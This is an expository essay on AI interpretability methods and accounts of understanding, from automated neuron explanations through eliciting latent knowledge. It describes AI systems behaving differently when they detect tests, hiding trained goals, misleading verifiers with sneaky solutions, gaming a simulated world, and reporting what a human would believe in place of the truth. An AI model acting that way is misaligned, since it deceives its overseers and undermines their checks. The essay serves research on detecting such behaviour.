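Researchers can test whether a particular group of people learns a particular concept in, say, a month. If the group fails, a better explanation might still have worked, so no such experiment could show that a concept is alien. Whether people can learn a concept within a fixed time is easier to test than whether they could ever learn it, and probably matters more to anyone deciding whether to use a model.

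### When a model writes the explanation

Large networks have too many parts for people to explain one by one, so researchers have handed much of the work to other models. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2023 with the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. Their method had three steps:

1. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to.
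2. GPT-4 then used only the description to guess the neuron's activation at each token of other passages.
3. The researchers scored the description by how well the guesses correlated with the real activations, where 1 is a perfect score.

More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but they covered only about one in 300 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. Descriptions written by people also scored poorly.

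The score measures simulatability with GPT-4 as the reader. GPT-4 can read far more descriptions than a person, who would need 25,600 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work, to check them all at five minutes each. But the scores are relative to GPT-4, which might make good use of a description that confuses people. A person could score a random sample of 300 neurons in 25 hours and compare her scores with GPT-4's. If they agreed closely, she would have some reason to trust GPT-4's scores for the other neurons.

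An accurate description of when a neuron is active doesn't explain what the neuron does. Joshi and colleagues point out that these scores are evidence of association only. They also cite work by Heap and colleagues in which such scores were high even for random structure, so automated explanations, like probes, need to be compared with results from an untrained network. Some descriptions, such as "responds to important words", are also so vague that they can fit nearly any activation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that small changes would make them fit the facts less well or become more complicated.

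A stricter test replaces the real activations with the ones guessed from the description and checks whether the model still performs well. The OpenAI researcher Leo Gao recommends this kind of test in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He reports that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so they have to measure progress with weaker ones.

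Newer methods train a model to answer questions about another model's activations. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) introduces one of these, the Predictive Concept Decoder. One part compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and another answers questions about the model's behaviour using only this list. A person can read the list and check the answers against what the model does. But she reads the concepts as labels, and the decoder doesn't depend on these, so a label can be misleading even when the answers are right.

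Other methods use a verbaliser, a model that turns activations into sentences. A forum post, *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and that the verbaliser may fabricate the thoughts it is supposed to reveal. Verbal explanations can also be incomplete. If a decision depends on thousands of tiny influences, or on a variable like q that has no everyday name, a fluent sentence about it will probably leave most of this out, and the reader cannot tell from the sentence that anything is missing. Researchers can test a verbaliser on a model they have taught a secret, because they know what the verbaliser should find. Success on this test is weaker evidence that the verbaliser can find secrets a model acquired in some other way.

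### A model that teaches its user

In 2025, Been Kim and colleagues proposed "agentic interpretability", in which the model itself helps a person to understand it through conversation. The model keeps track of what the person knows and adjusts its explanations to match. If the office worker already knows about deadlines, the email model might move on to an unusual case and prompt her to predict its decision. Kim and colleagues hope that such conversations could teach people concepts that only machines now have.

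They admit that the method may sacrifice completeness and is less suitable where the stakes are high and the model might be deceptive. They also expect it to be hard to evaluate because the person is part of the process, and another office worker would ask different questions and get different explanations.

A tester could still give the office worker new emails before and after the conversation to see whether her predictions improve, much as Barman and colleagues would test a student before and after lessons. An honest model could fail this test because it may be unable to describe accurately how it works. Claude's account of its own addition was wrong, and we needn't assume it was trying to deceive anyone. A deceptive model could pass by teaching her accurately about ordinary emails and never mentioning the rare ones it treats differently.

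### Proofs about a network

Explanations that need no human reader avoid some of these problems. Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to pick the largest of several numbers. They then turned explanations of these networks into proofs of a lower bound on each one's accuracy, a statement of the form "This network is right on at least 90% of inputs."

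The most obvious way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on every input. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. A researcher who discovers that the network attends more to larger numbers, and copies the number it attends to most, can do much less work. In a simplified version, she could check how much more the network attends to one number than another for each of the 64², or 4,096, pairs, and work out from these what it must do with four numbers. But she has to assume the worst about every detail she hasn't checked, so she can usually guarantee only a lower accuracy than the network has.

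Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs and measured this trade-off between a short proof and a strong guarantee. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism and tended to give weaker guarantees. Explanations more faithful to the network led to stronger guarantees. Length alone can't measure understanding, because "The accuracy is at least 0%" has a very short proof. The best evidence of understanding is a proof that is short for the strength of its guarantee.

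This standard doesn't depend on human concepts. A program can check the proof, so a person only needs to understand what the proof shows and have reason to trust the program. She may then know that the network is accurate without knowing why, like a mathematician with a computer proof too long to read.

The statement has to be exact, however. "The largest number" has a definition that a program can apply, but "an urgent email" and "an honest answer" don't. The method can also fail when small parts of the network remain unexplained. Suppose the right answer leads by 2 points, and ten unexplained parts can each raise or lower the lead by 0.3. In the worst case they lower it by 3 and reverse the answer, so the proof fails. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for larger networks, which have many more such parts.

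### Estimates that anyone can overturn

The worst case in that example is unlikely. If each of the ten parts is equally likely to push in either direction, independently of the others, they reverse the answer in 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations, or about 1% of the time. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wants to explain networks with this kind of reasoning, which it calls heuristic argument. In 2022, its researchers Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu described the basic rule as a presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise.

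For example, suppose a model gives a dangerous answer only when two internal signals are active together, and each is active for one prompt in 1,000. If we assume the signals are independent, we would expect a dangerous answer once in a million prompts. Then someone notices that a certain phrase activates both signals and appears in one prompt in 2,000. The estimate rises to at least one in 2,000, or 500 times higher. A tester who tried 1,000 random prompts would have had about a 60% chance of seeing no dangerous answer.

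The center has also proposed a way to score such explanations:

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

A good explanation makes the total low. This criterion closely resembles the minimum description length principle, with the explanation as the hypothesis. Neither requires the explanation to suit a human reader. A computer could in theory find, use and score an explanation that nobody reads.

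Heuristic arguments can cover cases that proofs can't, but they don't give certainty. Unlike a correct proof, which stays correct whatever people discover later, an estimate can be badly wrong because of one overlooked connection. A person can compare the estimates with samples when an event is common. But the method is attractive because of rare events, and for those she mostly has to trust that the search for connections was thorough.

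### Judging explanations by their usefulness

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team recommends choosing problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measuring progress by results. One reason is that networks have proved hard to take apart. When researchers disable one component, others may compensate, which hides what the first one did. Systems also increasingly work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so there is much more to explain.

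Another reason is the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged them largely by how accurately the features rebuilt the activations, without knowing how much accuracy was enough. Results on practical tasks were mixed. The team had predicted that classifiers built from these features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The features were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

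The team now favours *proxy tasks*, which researchers can attempt on today's models. Success on them would be evidence of progress towards a more distant goal. The team's main example involves Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing safety tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to make a steering vector, a list of numbers they could subtract from the activations to make the model less aware that it was being tested. When they subtracted the vector, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

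The researchers only partly understood the model, yet they found a problem that the ordinary tests had missed. A person can check the rate of misbehaviour by reading what the model does. Google DeepMind acknowledges that it is harder to check whether subtracting the vector revealed the model's usual behaviour outside tests or caused some of the misbehaviour itself. Subtracting unrelated vectors of the same size would help, because if they also produced a rate of 8%, the result would have little to do with awareness of tests.

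Proxy tasks can also measure understanding. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, one group of researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to find it. Like a simulatability test, this task has a definite answer that a person can check, and it doesn't require the investigators to explain every part of the network.

### Objections to the pragmatic turn

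Joshi and colleagues object that a proxy task is informative only if it rules out internal mechanisms that would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. For example, a lie detector might recognise only models that write "I should lie now" before they lie. It could get a perfect score on such cases and still miss a model that plans its lies more carefully. Google DeepMind gives this example too, and advises researchers to keep looking for ways in which a proxy could mislead them. The two groups disagree mainly about whether researchers need a causal theory to predict when a proxy will fail in this way.

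Gao thinks that a deep understanding of why a safety method works makes the method more likely to keep working on future models, or at least gives some warning before it fails. He also thinks complete explanations are achievable. The circuit that researchers used in 2022 to explain a simple language task had more than two dozen attention heads, with over 1,500 channels in total. Gao and his colleagues have explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and he says a day's work is often enough to understand such a circuit fully. But they did this by training new models with very few connections, and it is not yet known whether the method works on existing models.

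A commenter on Gao's post doubts that anyone could fully understand a large model, even by looking up the details as needed. To be certain of one answer, a person would have to rule out any hidden structure elsewhere in the network that would make it wrong, which requires knowing about the whole network. The commenter adds that without certainty, it is unclear how the ambitious approach differs from the pragmatic one. The two may still differ in degree, because a person can check six channels much more thoroughly than 1,500.

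Others worry about what researchers will stop studying. Bau answered the pragmatic proposal at a research workshop by telling the story of Venetian glassmaking (*In Defense of Curiosity*, 2025). A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of Google DeepMind's post argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replies that most progress comes from small improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues more specifically that work on a model's internals now has to compete with methods that ignore them and need fewer resources, so the work that survives is whatever wins this competition, even if other work produced more understanding.

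Google DeepMind supports some curiosity-driven research but recommends a time limit. Its own team aims for two weeks, though it says the ideal length will vary. It advises researchers to then look for a task that tests what they think they have found. This gives people something to check early, but it could also lead researchers to abandon an idea whose first useful test is years away.

Looking inside a model may also be the wrong way to answer some questions about it. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that a probe for truth can't easily distinguish what a model believes from what it merely accepts. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it, and she might refuse to bet her house on it. Belief and acceptance could produce the same activations on the sentences a researcher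 used to train the probe. Friedman and Duede therefore want to combine work on internals with demanding tests of behaviour in many contexts. Beliefs should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the practical stakes change, so a researcher can vary the evidence and the stakes separately and see which changes the model's answers.

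## How the choice of account changes the design of language models

Researchers who explain a finished language model have to work with the representations its training produced. Developers, by contrast, can build human concepts into a model, reward it for writing things people can check, or let it find its own representations, which the developers translate later. Each choice fits some account of understanding, though developers usually justify it on practical grounds.

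### Building in human concepts

If understanding requires human concepts, one way to get it is to force a model to use them. A concept-bottleneck model works in two stages. An encoder g turns an input x into a list of concepts that people chose, and a predictor f works out the answer from this list alone, so the answer is f(g(x)). For example, g might decide whether an X-ray of a knee shows bone spurs and whether the joint has narrowed, scoring each as 0 or 1, and f might compute

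severity = 2 × spurs + narrowing

If g reports both, the severity is 3. A doctor who sees that the "spur" is only a shadow can change the spur's score to 0, which lowers the severity to 1. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested the design on grading arthritis and identifying birds, and found that correcting concepts this way substantially improved accuracy.

The doctor's correction intervenes on the model, not on the patient. It gives a better estimate for the same knee but doesn't predict what would happen if a surgeon removed a real spur. If the disease causes the spurs, removing one might leave the disease as severe as before, whatever f computes. A model can therefore use only human concepts and still have no causal model of its subject.

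Bottlenecks can also make a model less accurate because, as *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the chosen concepts may leave out information the task needs. Developers can recover some accuracy by having g pass on probabilities instead of zeros and ones, but according to *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), this lets other information leak through. A yes-or-no score carries at most 1 bit, while a probability with three decimal places can carry about 10. The last digits of "spurs: 0.713" might encode which hospital took the X-ray, and f could use that in its prediction. The model would then be accurate for reasons that its list of concepts doesn't reveal, and changing the score for spurs might not have the effect the doctor expects. *Caption Bottleneck Models* proposes replacing the scores with a description in ordinary language and keeping the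 two stages independent, which makes it harder for hidden information to pass between them.

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs, is the largest attempt to apply this design to language. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that it has over 100,000 concepts, far more than earlier models of this kind, and that the eventual goal is millions. According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, developers supplied only about 33,000 of the concepts, and the model learned about 100,000 more by itself. A third pathway, the residual, carries whatever neither set of concepts captures.

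Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes the loss in capability as a small, fixed "tax" and says that the design forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts. Guide Labs is reporting on its own product, and the second claim is hard to accept if predictions also depend on the residual. An outside tester could switch off the residual and measure how much worse the predictions become.

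Developers usually build concept bottlenecks so that people can inspect and correct them. This is a reason to want models that people understand, but it doesn't imply that a model without human concepts understands less. Someone with a human-relative account could claim that it does, but that would be a philosophical interpretation of the design rather than the developers' argument for it.

### Teaching a model what people find similar

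A less restrictive method keeps a network's architecture and adjusts which things it represents as similar. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues applied this method, which they called AligNet, to vision models in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). They had noticed that one model represented lizards as similar to certain plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background, whereas people group lizards with other animals.

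The training had four steps:

1. Take a dataset in which people saw three pictures and chose the odd one out.
2. Adjust the representations of one vision model, the teacher, until its choices and its uncertainty resemble people's.
3. Have the teacher judge a much larger set of triplets, each with two pictures from one group and one from another.
4. Train other vision models, the students, to reproduce the teacher's judgements without changing their parameters more than necessary.

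The students learn probabilities and not only choices. If S_ij is the similarity of pictures i and j, then, leaving out a scaling factor, the probability that i and j are the most similar pair is

e^(S_ij) / (e^(S_ij) + e^(S_ik) + e^(S_jk))

Suppose the teacher gives a lizard and a dog a similarity of 2, and each of them a similarity of 0 to a fern. The lizard and the dog then have a 79% chance of being the closest pair, and the other two pairs have 11% each. A student that instead gives the lizard and the fern a 79% chance has a loss of about 1.36 (using natural logarithms), and training reduces this loss by moving the lizard towards the dog.

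Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the student models on new judgements from 473 people. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, the original models agreed with the majority's choice 36% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. After training, all of the models agreed with it 66% to 69% of the time, more often than individual people did (62%).

The students also got better at some practical tasks. When classifying pictures after seeing one example of each class, they improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy on a set of deliberately difficult photographs rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The other 8 combinations did not improve, so *When AI “thinks” like us* (2025), a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, goes too far in claiming that the models showed no loss in performance.

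These gains are a reason to use human similarity judgements even for someone who rejects human-relative accounts. Muttenthaler and colleagues give robustness and interpretability as their reasons for using them. They also warn against copying people too closely, because human judgements contain mistakes and contradictions and may vary between cultures. Like other measures of similarity, these judgements also contain little information about causes.

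### Rewarding answers that people can check

Developers can also train a model to write for a human reader without trying to change its concepts. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues studied this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with 45 seconds to check each solution made nearly twice as many mistakes as they did with solutions written before this training.

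To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues trained a strong model, the prover, against a much weaker one, the verifier. The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, and the process started again. Ideally, the verifier would end up accepting every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejecting every wrong one from the sneaky prover.

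In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 15 × 5 = 75. Both multiplications are right, so a hurried reader could miss that the solution used the wrong multiplier for Shawna's age.

As training went on, people got better at judging the helpful solutions, even though the prover had only learned to convince a small model. But the helpful prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as it did when training rewarded correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax. The method also needs problems with known answers, and they tried it on only one dataset.

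To avoid the legibility tax, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, used one model to solve the problem and another, the translator, to turn the solution into a form that a verifier can check while keeping the same answer. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained with a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues'. Combining the two jobs may not have caused the whole tax, since Kim and Lee acknowledge that the single model might have done better if it could have reasoned before writing its proof. They also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

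A translated proof can show that an answer is correct without showing how the solver found it. Kirchner and colleagues similarly distinguish legibility, which lets a reader check a solution, from explainability, which concerns how the model reasoned. A legible solution is therefore good evidence of understanding on an ability account, but it reveals little about the model's internal representations. OpenAI says it wants legible solutions because people may one day need to check the work of systems more capable than themselves, and this need exists on any account of understanding.

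Many language models now write out reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read these steps for signs of mistakes or bad intentions. But training that rewards only correct answers can make the steps harder to read, as it did with the mathematics solutions, and even readable steps may not match how the model reached its answer.

### Making the network itself readable

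A network can be hard to read even when the solution it has learned is readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the network readable too. They trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. The sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000, so each neuron had few connections for a person to trace.

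They then looked for the smallest part of each network that could do one of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right mark to close a quotation. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later component finds the mark using the first neuron and copies its type from the second.

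Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and outputs two closing brackets if the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket gives 0.10 and a nested list with two gives 0.20, so the circuit closes both correctly. But after 40 tokens, the nested list gives only 0.05, so the circuit closes it with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of failure from the circuit and then confirmed it, both in the sparse model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

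The readable circuit is an impressive result for people who want to understand the model, but it shows that the model has no reliable way to count brackets and relies on an average that works for short lists. On an internal-model account, a readable circuit can reveal how little a model understands, and making the circuit readable doesn't improve the model's representation of its subject.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. They expect sparse models never to match the most capable ordinary ones, and they had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope instead to use sparse models to study ordinary ones, by training a sparse model with "bridges" that convert its activations into an ordinary model's and back. In an early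 test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across a bridge, which made an ordinary model much more likely to choose the other mark.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can explain many single weights in sparse models but not in ordinary ones. Both works aim to help people understand the model, and Gao and colleagues say so explicitly. They also concede that a circuit's small size is only a rough proxy for whether people can understand it.

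### Leaving the representations free

On a model-relative account, a developer has less reason to accept these drawbacks. The model can use any variables as long as it answers questions about interventions correctly, so the developer can concentrate on what the model learns from. Developers who train models this way usually want better performance, and few defend a theory of understanding.

The network that predicted orbits did not learn the law of gravity, so training a model only to predict observations may not be enough. One remedy is to add the results of interventions to the training data, but the data have to record which results came from interventions. Suppose that storms come on 20% of days and that, when nobody touches it, a barometer is low on exactly those days. A training set has 1,000 ordinary days and 1,000 days on which someone forced the needle down. The needle is low on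 1,200 days, and 400 of them have storms. A model that can't tell the two kinds of day apart will learn that a low needle means a 33% chance of a storm. The correct figures are 100% if nobody touched the needle and 20% if somebody forced it down.

Some evidence suggests that more varied experience helps. The taxi network trained on random walks had a much better map than those trained on shortest routes, perhaps because a random turn, like a randomised experiment, shows what happens after choices that drivers rarely make. Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to imitate an experimenter, and the agents could later discover causal connections in new systems. But these were small networks in artificial settings. Language models are already trained on many reports of experiments, so it is unclear how much they would gain from more intervention data.

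A third option is to train a world model that predicts the result of each possible action, and then let an agent practise inside it. The agent can try dangerous or expensive actions without real consequences, but it also learns the world model's mistakes. If the simulated weather follows the barometer, an agent trying to water crops might learn to push the barometer's needle down to make it rain. Chen and colleagues mention a related trade-off for synthetic data, which can improve a system's performance while weakening its connection to the real world. If models train repeatedly on their own output, its quality can collapse.

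### The diamond in the vault

An AI system could have a perfect world model and still leave its owner unaware of what is happening. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

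The owner wants the camera to show the diamond on its pedestal, but an action could produce that picture by replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. To predict the picture correctly, the predictor probably has to represent the fake somehow. The owner therefore wants a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

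An obvious way to train the reporter is to use simple cases in which people are confident of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's own variables into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents only what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond. The *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the video and the actions would believe, and reports that.

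| What happens | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief leaves a fake that nobody could detect | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data can contain cases like the first two but not the third, because people would mislabel the third. If there are 10,000 simple cases with correct labels, both reporters score 100%. If people mislabel 20 of them, the human simulator copies the mistakes and still scores 100%. The direct translator scores 99.8%, so training would favour the wrong reporter.

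Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to improve the data. Someone could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the cases truthfully. This would expose a reporter that copies an ordinary observer, but not one that copies an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. A trick based on physics that nobody knows would still fool that reporter. AI assistants could teach people the missing physics, but explaining a discovery in human terms might take much more computation than training a network to use it. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model might contain nothing recognisable as a diamond.

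The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another idea, from a competition on the problem. Developers could reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the human simulator gives the same answer for a real diamond and a perfect fake. But a reporter could vary its answers without becoming more honest. If a person watching the video would estimate a 1% chance of a fake, the reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of randomness and answer "no" in 1% of cases, whether or not the diamond is there.

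Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal as soon as they can describe one plausible way for it to fail. They don't claim that real training would usually produce a human simulator. If networks tend to arrive at human concepts by themselves, the direct translator might be simple and easy to learn.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021) expressed hope for significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards a clear explanation of why the problem is hard. Newer models that answer questions about another model's activations are effectively reporters, and researchers can test them on planted secrets. But people already understand a planted secret, as they do the vault operator's trick, so success doesn't show that a reporter could reveal a fact that people have no way to discover for themselves.

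### Why the owner still needs a report

Suppose the predictor meets every requirement of a model-relative account and correctly predicts the result of any action in the vault, using variables that no person has ever thought of. Its owner still has to decide whether to approve a plan, and the owner cares about the diamond, not the predictor's variables. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a human's. A model-relative account allows the two models to differ, and the more they differ, the harder the mapping may be to find.

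The owner doesn't need a translation of everything. Christiano and colleagues point out that an honest "no" is enough to reject a plan, even if nobody understands how the tampering works. A full explanation of the fake might need a variable with a definition 10 billion words long, but the model can report in one sentence that the diamond is gone. The model can therefore keep its own concepts as long as it can report reliably on the few things people need to know.

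Reliability is the hard part because the methods for training models to give legible answers don't ensure it. A verifier can learn to recognise correct solutions to school mathematics because its developers know the answers, but nobody can label undetectable fakes for it to learn from.

Building the guard from human concepts would make its reports easier to read but limit what it could detect. If a thief used physics that people don't know, a guard with only human concepts might be unable to represent the attack, and then it couldn't stop the thief or warn the owner. A residual pathway like the one in Steerling-8B might let the guard detect the attack, but the owner would then need a translation of whatever passed through that pathway.
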